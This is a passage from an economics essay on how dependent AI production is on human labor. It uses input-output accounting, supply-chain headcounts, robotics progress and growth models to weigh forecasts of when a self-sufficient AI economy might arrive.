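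Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. They cite figures that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, the type used for AI, kept improving for longer, so these figures are a poor guide to AI hardware today. Better algorithms can also substitute for better chips. They cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic improvements helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. But if progress in chips and algorithms slowed, more computing power would require proportionally more spending, and much of the remaining automation might not be worth the price.

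Automation could stay uneconomical long after it became possible. One analysis looked at tasks that computer vision systems could already do. Even if the cost of automating those tasks fell by half every year, employing people would still be cheaper for some of them for decades. Those workers would keep earning wages, so labor's share would reflect the price of machines as well as what machines can do.

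Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model the production of computing power instead of assuming that it grows. This matters a lot for the removal test, because setting human labor to zero in Restrepo's equation leaves computing power, Q, unchanged. If people still make the chips, removing those people stops Q from growing, and Q shrinks as old chips fail. In Restrepo's final state, machines should be able to make the chips too, but until then the equation would understate the loss from removing human labor over any long period.

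Bara objects that physical work may be much harder to automate than Restrepo's examples suggest. Restrepo covers physical work, but he assumes that AI systems can control whatever hardware they need, and he treats energy as part of Q. Bara's example gives cognitive and physical work equal weight. In it, replacing an hour of human effort takes 10^14 computer operations for cognitive work and 10^21 for physical work. Available computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows about 22 percent annually.

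In the example, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labor's share of cost drops from 100 to 50 percent. It stays there for about 80 years, until computing power is plentiful enough for machines to do the physical work too, and then falls to zero. During those 80 years, output without people would be zero, because both kinds of work are essential. Nobody could tell from labor's share that this was about to change.

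Bara describes the numbers as rough estimates, and the dates depend heavily on them. If physical work took a tenth as much computing power, machines would take over that work 11.5 years sooner. If computing power doubled every year, the takeover would come after about 27 years instead of 92. So the objection supports a long delay only if computing power grows fairly slowly or physical work is that demanding. People would remain necessary forever only if there were a task machines could never do or a limit on computing power, and Bara doesn't show that either is likely.

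### What an AI developer's accounts reveal

AI companies already spend far more on computing than on staff. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic's compensation costs in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. Together with the $1.7 billion total, that average implies about 5,300 employees.

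*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the same quarter as $16.96 billion. Adding the $567 million loss gives operating costs of about $17.5 billion, of which staff made up roughly 10 percent. Computing power rented under short-term contracts cost $5.0 billion, about three times as much as staff, and that excludes computing power bought under longer contracts. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a fuller figure for computing in the first half of the year, which was just over half of operating costs in that period.

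The withdrawal table also starts from a 10 percent staff share, and the loss from removing everyone there ranges from 19 to 100 percent. Nobody has measured σ for an AI company, so the accounts don't narrow that range.

The price of computing also affects labor's share of cost. According to Rijo, comparable computing power cost Anthropic significantly more under its short-term contracts than under its multi-year ones. If the company had paid half as much for the same chips, its costs would have been $2.5 billion lower and the staff share would have been 11.3 percent instead of 9.7, with the same people doing the same work.

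The amount of computing affects the staff share even more. Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. That alone would have pushed the staff share down sharply, even if AI had not taken over any tasks from employees. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $45 billion a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion a year it now spends on staff. The staff share could fall much further just because the company was serving more customers.

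High pay, by contrast, suggests that a company depends on its workers. If Anthropic hires sensibly, it expects a typical employee to be worth about $1.3 million a year, so labor's low share of cost reflects how few employees there are and how much computing power each one works with. But this is evidence about losing one employee, not all of them. An employee's expected worth also depends on the company's guesses about the future, since researchers working on the next model add nothing to this quarter's sales. If those researchers all left tomorrow, revenue might hold steady for months while the company fell behind its competitors.

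Anthropic's staff bill also covers only the people it employs directly. Part of the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing went to other companies' workers, including people who make the chips and keep the power on. If Anthropic ran its own data centers instead of renting computing power, the technicians' pay would move from the computing bill to the staff bill, and labor's share would rise even though the same people were doing the same work.

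## Human labor embodied in machines, materials and energy

A data center can run with very few employees because people elsewhere do most of the work. Factory workers made its chips, a construction crew put up the building, and other people operate and repair the power plants that supply its electricity. Even if the owner automated every job inside the building, the data center would still depend on the labor of all these people.

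Counting the people whose labor goes into machines, materials and energy means tracing the supply chain backward, which has no end point because industries supply each other. Chip factories use electricity, for example, and power plants use equipment that contains chips. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to handle such loops.

### Leontief's input–output method

Leontief compiled tables of what each industry in an economy buys from every other industry. Let lⱼ be the labor that industry j employs directly per dollar of output, and let aᵢⱼ be the value of product i that it uses up per dollar of output. The total labor behind a dollar of output, vⱼ, is the industry's own labor plus the labor behind everything it uses:

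vⱼ = lⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢaᵢⱼ.

Each industry has an equation like this, and solving them all at once deals with the loops. If l and v are rows of numbers with one entry per industry, and A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ, then

v = l + vA, and so v = l(I − A)^(−1).

I is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1. Economists call (I − A)^(−1) the Leontief inverse. It equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, which gives

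v = l + lA + lA² + lA³ + …

Here l is the labor of the industry's own workers, lA is the labor of its suppliers' workers, lA² is the labor of the suppliers' suppliers' workers, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero as long as the economy produces more than it uses up.

The Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti arrived at the same totals by grouping labor by final product instead of by industry. His "vertically integrated sector" contains all the labor that goes into one final product, so the sector for computing would include part of the work of miners and electricians. In the 1960s, Pasinetti showed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that simple algebra converts the labor figures of an input–output table into those of vertically integrated sectors. He observed in *The Notion of Vertical Integration in Economic Analysis* (1980) that economists rarely mention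 the idea but use it widely, often without realizing it.

### An example with three industries

Here is a small economy with industries for computing, equipment, and materials and power. Labor is in dollars of wages.

| Used per dollar of output | Computing | Equipment | Materials and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | $0.03 | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| Equipment | $0.50 | – | $0.10 |
| Materials and power | $0.20 | $0.30 | – |

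The rest of each dollar goes to profits, rent and taxes. Equipment and materials depend on each other, so we have to solve for them together:

v(equipment) = 0.25 + 0.30 × v(materials)

v(materials) = 0.30 + 0.10 × v(equipment).

The answers are about $0.351 for equipment and $0.335 for materials and power. For computing,

v(computing) = 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.351 + 0.20 × 0.335 ≈ $0.27.

That is nine times the labor that the computing industry employs directly. The data center's own staff account for 3 cents, its direct suppliers' workers for 18.5 cents, and the workers at those suppliers' suppliers for 5 cents. Workers further back in the supply chain add less than a cent.

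If the data center replaced all its staff with machines, embodied labor would fall only to $0.24. Automating nine tenths of the labor in the equipment industry would lower it to $0.15, even if the data center kept all its staff.

Embodied labor reaches zero only when every industry in the chain has stopped using labor, because no term in the sum can be negative. A true zero would therefore be excellent evidence that AI no longer needed people, if the table included everything AI uses, including replacements for worn-out machines. A figure above zero is much harder to interpret. If it fell from 27 cents to 1 cent, people would be doing far less of the work per dollar of computing, but computing might still stop without them.

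### Accounting for worn-out equipment

Ordinary input–output tables would give a much lower figure for this economy. They count the purchase of a long-lasting machine as investment, not as an input used up in production, so the whole equipment row would disappear from A. Embodied labor in computing would then seem to be 3 cents plus 20 percent of 30 cents, or 9 cents.

The missing 18 cents matter a great deal for an industry whose main expense is chips that fail or become obsolete within several years. To include them, we add each year's wear on equipment to A. A company that buys $600 million of chips with a six-year life uses up about $100 million of them a year. We count that $100 million when measuring the labor needed to keep its data centers at their present size, and the whole $600 million when measuring the labor that goes into their current growth.

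*Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* (Bivens, 2019) corrects tables from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics in this way. The tables estimate how many jobs in each industry it takes to meet $1 million of demand for a given product. Bivens added the jobs needed to replace worn-out buildings and machines.

| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
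| Data processing and hosting | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Industrial machinery | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Electric power | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Construction | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Metal ore mining | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Data processing, the closest category to an AI data center, had more than three supplier jobs for every direct job, and electric power had four. Counting only the people on site would miss most of the labor in both industries.

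The correction for wear is rough. Bivens took the share of each industry's output that goes to owners of capital, treated all of it as spending on replacements, and assigned 40 percent to construction and 60 percent to equipment. But owners' income includes profit, and a profitable company may have little equipment to replace. For example, by this method businesses that collect fees on intangible assets such as patents and trademarks support 5.8 supplier jobs per $1 million, more than car manufacturers do, though they have hardly any machinery to wear out. The supplier figure for data processing could be too high for the same reason.

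Other features of the data could make it too low for AI. The figures date from before the boom in AI data centers, which spend far more on chips than ordinary web hosting does. The bureau's tables also cover only domestic employment, so they miss the work that people in Taiwan put into an imported chip.

More recent official figures are hard to get. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* page, the bureau removed all of these tables on February 6, 2026, after finding errors in the underlying data. It planned to publish corrected tables with its next employment projections. Bivens used a much earlier edition, which may not have had the same errors.

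### How many people work in the stack

Companies' own headcounts are more recent. TSMC had more than 90,000 employees at the end of 2025, about 17 times Anthropic's staff of roughly 5,300. But TSMC made chips for 534 customers that year. High-performance computing brought in 58 percent of its revenue, and that category includes PCs, tablets and game consoles as well as AI servers. If staff time were proportional to revenue, about 52,000 employees would work on this category, an unknown number of them on AI. The headcount also leaves out workers at TSMC's suppliers and at the companies that make the memory chips AI servers need.

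One of those suppliers is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time employees. ASML sold 535 systems that year, so it had about 82 employees for each one, though many of them maintained older machines or developed new ones. It also bought from 5,100 suppliers, whose workers aren't included in the total. Many of ASML's machines make chips that aren't used for AI.

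For power, construction and mining, a headcount of the whole industry would be much less informative, because most of the workers serve other customers. The jobs per $1 million in Bivens's table are more useful if someone knows how much AI companies spend on each product, directly and through suppliers. But these figures are industry averages, and electric power includes both nuclear plants and solar farms, which have very different staffs.

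Such averages can be far off for the companies that matter most to AI. TSMC says it had 40 percent of a market worth $305 billion in 2025, which implies sales of about $122 billion and 0.7 employees per $1 million of sales. Bivens's figure for American makers of semiconductors and other components was 3.0. Inflation and differences in what the companies make explain some of the gap, and productivity may explain more. High prices also lower the amount of labor per dollar of sales without changing how many people the company needs.

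Where data are available, hours or jobs per chip, or per unit of computing, are better measures of labor than wages. If labor is measured in wages, an engineer who earns $200,000 counts as much as four miners who earn $50,000 each. The wage bill behind a chip could also fall by half because a company moved its factory to a country with lower pay, even if the work took as many hours.

### Labor used and labor needed

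All of these figures describe the labor that companies used, rather than the minimum they needed. When it announced its 2025 results, ASML said it would cut about 1,700 jobs, or 4 percent of its workforce, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASML Delivers Record 2025 Profit as AI Driven Chip Demand Accelerates*. It also had record orders, so it evidently thought it could meet growing demand with fewer than its 44,000 employees. Its headcount does not show how many more jobs it could cut. For the same reason, TSMC's headcount of 90,000 does not refute Cotra's guess that a mostly automated AI civilization might need only thousands of people.

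Embodied labor also includes a lot of work that nobody has to repeat soon. In the three-industry example, about 18 of the 27 cents come from labor used to make the data center's equipment, and 7 cents come from labor used to produce its materials and power. The total includes both kinds of labor, even though the data center needs the power plant workers every day and won't need the chipmakers again until chips begin to fail.

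When people do have to repeat old work, it may not be as simple as spending the same number of hours again. ASML's *Strategic report* describes the company's efforts to support the PAS 5500, a lithography machine introduced in the early 1990s. Nearly all of these machines are still in use, and ASML wants to keep them running until at least 2035. But some of the electronics are obsolete, and the company is losing knowledge as experienced engineers retire, so it is recovering documentation, reverse-engineering parts and redesigning critical components. An input–output table would include the wages for this work but would not show that few people know how to do it.

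### A small input can stop everything

Suppose the data center's equipment contains a mineral from a single mine, and the mineral accounts for a tenth of a cent of each dollar spent on computing. If 30 percent of its price is labor, the miners contribute $0.0003, or about 0.1 percent of the labor embodied in computing. If there is no substitute and no stockpile, production of new equipment stops when the miners stop working. The size of an input is therefore a poor guide to the damage from losing all of it, as Baqaee and Farhi's comparison of Walmart with electricity also shows.

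ASML has faced a mild version of this risk. In 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earth elements, which go into magnets in ASML's machines. ASML, a company with €32.7 billion in sales, considered a magnet shortage serious enough to need a dedicated team. It had started preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers. China then suspended the restrictions until November 10, 2026, under a trade agreement with the United States. Because ASML had time and staff to prepare, the episode doesn't show that chipmaking would have stopped.

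Adding up labor along the supply chain hides such weak points. Two products could each embody 27 cents of labor even if one has a dozen interchangeable suppliers at every stage and the other depends on a single mine at the start. Santini and Araujo (2024) make a related criticism of Pasinetti, that his method starts from the connections between industries but doesn't explicitly consider the role those connections play as the economy changes.

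### Where to stop counting

The workers who run power plants need food, housing and medical care, and somebody had to teach them the job. It isn't obvious whether the work of the farmers, doctors and teachers should count as labor embodied in computing.

Bivens separately counts "induced" jobs, which depend on what workers spend and the taxes they pay. For data processing, they add 4.5 jobs per $1 million to the 8.4 direct and supplier jobs. The 4.5 figure depends heavily on an assumption that workers' spending supports half as many jobs again, adjusted for their pay. Bivens calls this conservative, but other research suggests that estimates of job multipliers are often too high. The Upjohn Institute's *What are realistic job multipliers?* reports that Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland put the typical multiplier for an American state at about 2.0, meaning one extra job for each job created,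 compared with the 2.7 that policymakers had been using.

Whether to include these jobs depends on the question. The work of feeding power plant workers is not an additional obstacle to AI's independence, because AI would no longer need it once machines ran the power plants. But if the question is how large a human society AI would need to keep a thousand irreplaceable specialists, the farmers and doctors count. Teachers also count if the arrangement has to last longer than the specialists' careers.

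### Separating critical inputs from the rest

Some of the labor in an input–output table goes into things that producers could easily do without for a while. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals, presumably for staff canteens and entertaining clients, but their furnaces can run without them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns were closing some industries while others stayed open, so Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020), in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, needed to know which purchases producers required to keep operating.

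Pichler and colleagues asked the research firm IHS Markit to survey 30 of its industry analysts. For each of 55 industries, an analyst judged whether the industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs, assuming that companies had no inventories. The analysts rated each input as essential, important but not essential, or not essential. Pichler and colleagues renamed the "essential" inputs "critical" to avoid confusion with the "essential" industries that governments allowed to stay open.

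Of about 3,200 ratings, 15 percent were critical, 11 percent important and 73 percent non-critical. Electricity and gas were rated critical most often, for almost 60 percent of industries, followed by land transport and telecommunications, each for about half. Repair and installation of machinery was critical to 17 industries, even over a period of just two months.

Pichler and colleagues built these ratings into a model of the British economy. Each day, an industry's output is the smallest of three quantities:

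- what its available workers can produce
- what its stocks of critical inputs allow
- what its customers have ordered.

Steel production stops without iron but continues without restaurant meals. The usual modeling assumptions are less realistic because they treat all inputs alike. Treating every input as critical implies that closing restaurants would shut down the steel industry. Using one elasticity of substitution for all inputs, as many models do, implies that a steelmaker can make up for missing iron by using more energy.

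In May 2020 a model by Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues predicted that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower than at the end of 2019. *In and out of lockdown* (2021) compares this with the first official estimate, a fall of 22.1 percent. The median forecast from other institutions had been 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England had expected 30 percent. When the researchers treated every input as critical and applied severe shocks, the simulated economy collapsed almost completely.

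The forecast is good evidence that treating all inputs as critical is a mistake, but it only weakly supports the individual ratings. Pichler and colleagues found that several combinations of model and shocks fit the data well, because a more rigid model with milder shocks can give the same total as a more flexible one with harsher shocks. The original forecast was off by an average of 14 percentage points for individual industries. Nearly every industry was rated by only one analyst, though mining and basic metals had three each. It was also unclear how to treat the "important" inputs, which were counted as non-critical in the 2020 version and half-critical in the 2021 version.

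The ratings could still improve an estimate of embodied labor. Removing the non-critical purchases from A before calculating v would leave only the labor behind inputs that production can't go two months without. For a chip factory, that would exclude the canteen cooks and keep the people who run the power supply.

The two-month limit affects the results as much as the analysts' judgment does. Education and scientific research are each counted as critical only once, probably because the study automatically counted every industry as critical to itself. But over twenty years, a chip industry without newly trained engineers would be in serious trouble unless machines could replace them.

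Each of the 55 industries is also very broad. The analysts rated mining as a whole, so they couldn't distinguish a common metal with many sources from a rare one with a single source. They also rated the need for products rather than for the workers who make them, so a rating of electricity as critical to chipmaking doesn't show whether a power plant could run for two months with nobody there. The model assumes that an industry's capacity falls in proportion to the labor it loses, so in the model an industry with no workers produces nothing, however automated it is.

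## When a high automation share is still evidence that independence is near

A high automation share might still help predict when an industry will stop depending on human labor, even though it doesn't measure how dependent the industry is today. The argument for this has three premises. Automating the remaining tasks becomes more profitable as fewer of them are left. AI and robots are becoming general enough to take over many of those tasks at once. And companies in the AI production stack will use new machines soon after the machines work.

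The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a high share is if independence is near than if it is far off. Suppose someone thinks "near" and "far" are equally likely, and gives the share an 80 percent chance of passing 95 percent within ten years if independence is near and a 40 percent chance if it is far. If the share does pass 95 percent in that time, they should raise their probability of "near" from 50 to 67 percent. But Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of most jobs and keep people for the rest. If he is right, a high share is almost as likely when independence is far off as when it is near, so it is hardly evidence for either.

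### The reward for automating the last tasks

In the earlier example, machines do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5. Suppose an inventor offers a way for the same machines to do the remaining 10 percent as well as people do.

| Machines per worker | Output now | Output with the invention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 81 | 50 | 82 | 64% |
| 729 | 90 | 730 | 711% |

Nobody would pay for the invention with nine machines per worker, but with 729 it would multiply output by eight. The reward for ending the Baumol effect therefore grows as machines per worker increase. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expects "intense economic incentives" to steer innovation toward bottleneck tasks. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* includes a warning that workers on such tasks face the highest risk of automation.

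The model by Farboodi and colleagues has a related mechanism. When tasks are complements, firms put disproportionate capital into the tasks for which machines have little data. Those tasks then generate more data, so machines' productivity at newly automated tasks keeps pace with their productivity at the others.

A rough calculation supports Lee's doubt that replacing the staff of chip factories would pay well. If TSMC's 90,000 employees cost an average of $60,000 each, replacing them all would save $5.4 billion a year, less than 5 percent of the company's sales of about $122 billion. The new factories Cotra has in mind would be worth far more, since doubling TSMC's capacity could bring in another $122 billion a year. Collier noted that efforts to make more chips in the United States keep running short of trained people. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he wasn't sure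 that physical work was holding them back. He thought the shortage might be of people with specific expertise who are willing to work night shifts in case a machine breaks.

Cotra's argument works only if staff are the main limit on new factories. A chipmaker also needs buildings, power and lithography machines, and any of these could run short first. But the same reward applies to whichever is scarce, and people do some of the work of producing each one.

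The incentive to automate could still weaken when few workers are left. When 630 people look after 10,000 sites through remote robots, replacing them all would save at most $63 million a year out of a total cost of about $10 billion. The owners would have little reason to pay for the research, even though the sites would stop within days without those people. A shortage of such workers would sharply raise their wages and therefore the savings from replacing them, but if they stayed plentiful, the last few could remain essential for a long time because they were cheap to employ.

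### General-purpose machines and the tasks that are left

Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with purpose-built programs. Then coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions became possible at around the same time, because companies trained models on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects physical work to follow this pattern. Factory robots do one thing, and self-driving cars handle many situations but can only drive. She thinks general-purpose robots will come next and take over mining, construction, maintenance and unfamiliar jobs together.

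The objection is that the remaining tasks aren't a random sample. If machines take over the easiest tasks first, fast progress on the first 95 percent is weak evidence of how soon they will take over the other 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. But a machine that could learn most kinds of manual work wouldn't have to take over tasks in order of difficulty, so the strength of the objection depends on whether robots are becoming that general.

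The best sign that robots are learning to work in unfamiliar places comes from home trials. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes September tests in which humanoid robots from the company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, against 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior, so training on a broad range of human activity helped a great deal. But the robots still failed in 44 percent of trials, and mistakes matter less in making a bed than in running a power plant.

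In factories, the robots do better at much narrower jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with a 97 percent success rate, for a single type of fabric and product. Another maker's robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. But Aitu's general manager says humanoids can't yet run an entire production flow without people. They are also slow. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), Aitu's chief executive puts their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a person's, and they need different hands for different steps. According to the same article, humanoids still have difficulty driving screws, because they have to line up the thread and cope with nuts that are slightly the wrong size.

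Robot hands are improving. *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* (김, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has a new hand for its Atlas robot that drills holes in wood and tightens nuts with its fingertips. It is about the size of a human hand and has 13 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The human hand has roughly two dozen, along with about 17,000 touch sensors, according to *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but those sensors aren't durable enough for heavy use. No robot hand comes close to the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Newman also warns against judging by videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

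In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) quotes Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calling hands "a ruthless design trade-off." Designers who fit everything into the shape of a human hand end up with something fragile, expensive or both. It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* concludes that a truly general-purpose robot would need much better hands, especially to use tools made for people.

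Robots may not need perfect hands. Timothy Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, for example by giving them bigger knobs. He worries more about durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, while a human body can work for decades.

Durability matters even more if robots have to repair each other. Suppose a robot works 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot 20 hours. The fleet then spends a fifth of its working time on repairs, not counting time spent making spare parts. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the fleet couldn't keep itself running, however many robots it had.

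People who expect fast progress disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is their software. If she is right, improving it could quickly make existing bodies useful. Bayesian Investor thinks software is no longer the main obstacle and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If so, factories would have to build new bodies first. Newman thinks controlling a hand may be as hard as building one. Figure's results favor Cotra's view, since better training data raised the success rate so much, but they don't test whether the bodies would last.

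### From working machines to machines in use

Once AI can do the work, Cotra thinks regulation, culture and physical obstacles will delay its widespread use within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. In her essay for Planned Obsolescence, she argues that the industry isn't heavily regulated, doesn't mainly serve consumers and likes new technology. If a supplier automates too slowly, an AI company can move into that supplier's business. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the stack already, which would make the latest ones easier to install. She calls the speed of adoption an open research problem.

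Lee's experience as a reporter suggests the opposite. Six years before their debate, he visited a university where robots from the company Starship delivered lunch along the sidewalks. The robots were boxes on wheels that traveled at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but delivery robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were thin.

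His other example is the driverless car. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Jones makes a similar point in his slides, noting that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

For most of that time, though, driverless cars weren't good enough, so they are better evidence of how long the last percent takes than of the delay between ability and use. Starship is better evidence of that delay, since Lee doesn't think it needed a breakthrough, but delivering lunches earns far less than making AI chips. Cotra's reasons apply best to AI companies and chipmakers. They seem weaker for power grids and mines, which are often heavily regulated and have many customers besides AI companies.

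Robots also take time to build. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centers that collect training data, and about 30 percent, or 7,500, went into real work. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives a lower total, about 19,100, but puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, or over 13,000 robots. The two counts may define commercial use differently. Both show that shipments grew several-fold in a year and that working humanoids are still very rare.

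IDC expects annual humanoid shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, which means nearly doubling every year. If production kept doubling from about 50,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have made a million humanoids in total by 2030 and 100 million by 2036, ignoring any that wore out. Cotra imagines an AI civilization with millions of robots, whereas Lee talks about 100 million or a billion, so the same growth rate could support either view. Lee accepts that production and costs can follow predictable curves once they get going, but he doubts whether any current robot is good enough to start the curve.

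Early customer deployments suggest a slow start. According to Sellers, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant, and Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution center. Each did one task in one controlled area. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will use humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Tesla is more ambitious. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that the company would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, which is more than the level IDC expects the whole industry to pass in 2030.

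### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulated how automation might affect the economy over the coming decades. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set σ to 0.3 and assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is their estimate for US private business. In the fast version, the gap is 9.5 points, their figure for the computer industry.

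They ran both versions with three assumptions about which tasks machines eventually take over.

| Tasks machines eventually do | Capital's share of income | Growth, slow version | Growth, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Rises to 100% | Eventually explodes | Explodes before 2060 |
| All but a vanishing share | Settles near 36% | Rises very slowly toward 19% a year | Explodes by about 2060 |
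| All but about 3% | Falls to zero | Eventually slows to about 0.5% a year | Eventually slows to about 0.5% a year |

"Explodes" means that income in the equations becomes infinite at a particular date. Actual income can't become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

In the slow version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti describe the three paths as "indistinguishable for the next 75 years." The paths stay close because they differ only in the hardest tasks. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines kept taking over the remaining tasks at the slow version's starting rate of 1.7 percent a year, people's share would fall to 3 percent after about 110 years. At the fast version's starting rate of 4 percent, it would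 take about 46 years. Automation speeds up in the model, so the paths separate somewhat sooner than that.

However, the three cases differ in dependence from the start. Where machines eventually do everything, they can already do every task, though they are extremely bad at the hardest ones. If they could reassign themselves, they could produce at least a little without people. In the other two cases they could produce nothing. Where people keep a vanishing share, this is because no number of machines would be enough to do the tasks near the hard end. Two economies could therefore have the same automation share and the same growth for decades, with D below 1 in one and equal to 1 in the other. We can't tell from past trends which one we live in, because the data cover only tasks that machines have already taken over.

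The historical data don't even settle whether growth will explode in the middle case. That depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation and back, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is approximately

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3%,

where x is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year at the start, and 3 percent is the starting growth rate of total output. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which they set at 1 percent. Above 1, growth explodes. Their full calculation gives 0.95 for the slow version and 2.06 for the fast one. At 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, and at 0.90 it would be 9 percent. The Jones and Tonetti draft from January 2026 had Φ above 1 in its main simulation, so a revision of the estimates two months later was enough to move the economy across the line.

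Slow growth is also poor evidence that independence is far away. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes his case that electricity, combustion engines and computers all left US growth near 2 percent a year. An economy could therefore get most of the way to running without people while its growth rate barely changed.

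### Critics who expect faster automation

In the fast version, growth in 2040 has risen from nearly 10 percent in the March paper to 13 percent in Jones's slides from May. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040, and thinks robots will match a typical person at general labor around the end of this decade. He argues that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show how general-purpose AI affects the rate of automation. He also argues that the length of computer tasks AI can complete has grown rapidly, and that physical tasks will follow.

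The point about the data is fair. The inference from computer work to physical work is much weaker, because computer tasks don't wear out the machine that does them. Figure's robots would have about three years to go from finishing 56 percent of simple household tasks to matching people at general labor.

Coey objects to the structure of the model. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion, so researchers can't aim at the bottlenecks. The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it leaves out AI that improves itself. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow with investment in AI while the human population barely changed. Coey admits that suggesting these extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

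Digital workers would relieve shortages only in tasks that software can do, which don't include repairing a power line. Better research could matter more. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get harder to find as ideas accumulate, and represent this with a parameter of −2. Coey suggests that AI might make it easier for scientists to build on earlier work. If that raised the parameter only to −1.8, with everything else the same, Φ in the slow version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.02, and growth would explode in the middle case. Growth still wouldn't explode if people had to keep 3 percent of the tasks.

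### The forecasts

At the start of 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doesn't think anyone has built a robot with a person's full range of abilities, and he expects that going from the first such prototype to enough cheap, repairable robots will take another 10 to 20 years. If he is right about how long that takes, Cotra's ten-year timeline would require a suitable prototype almost immediately.

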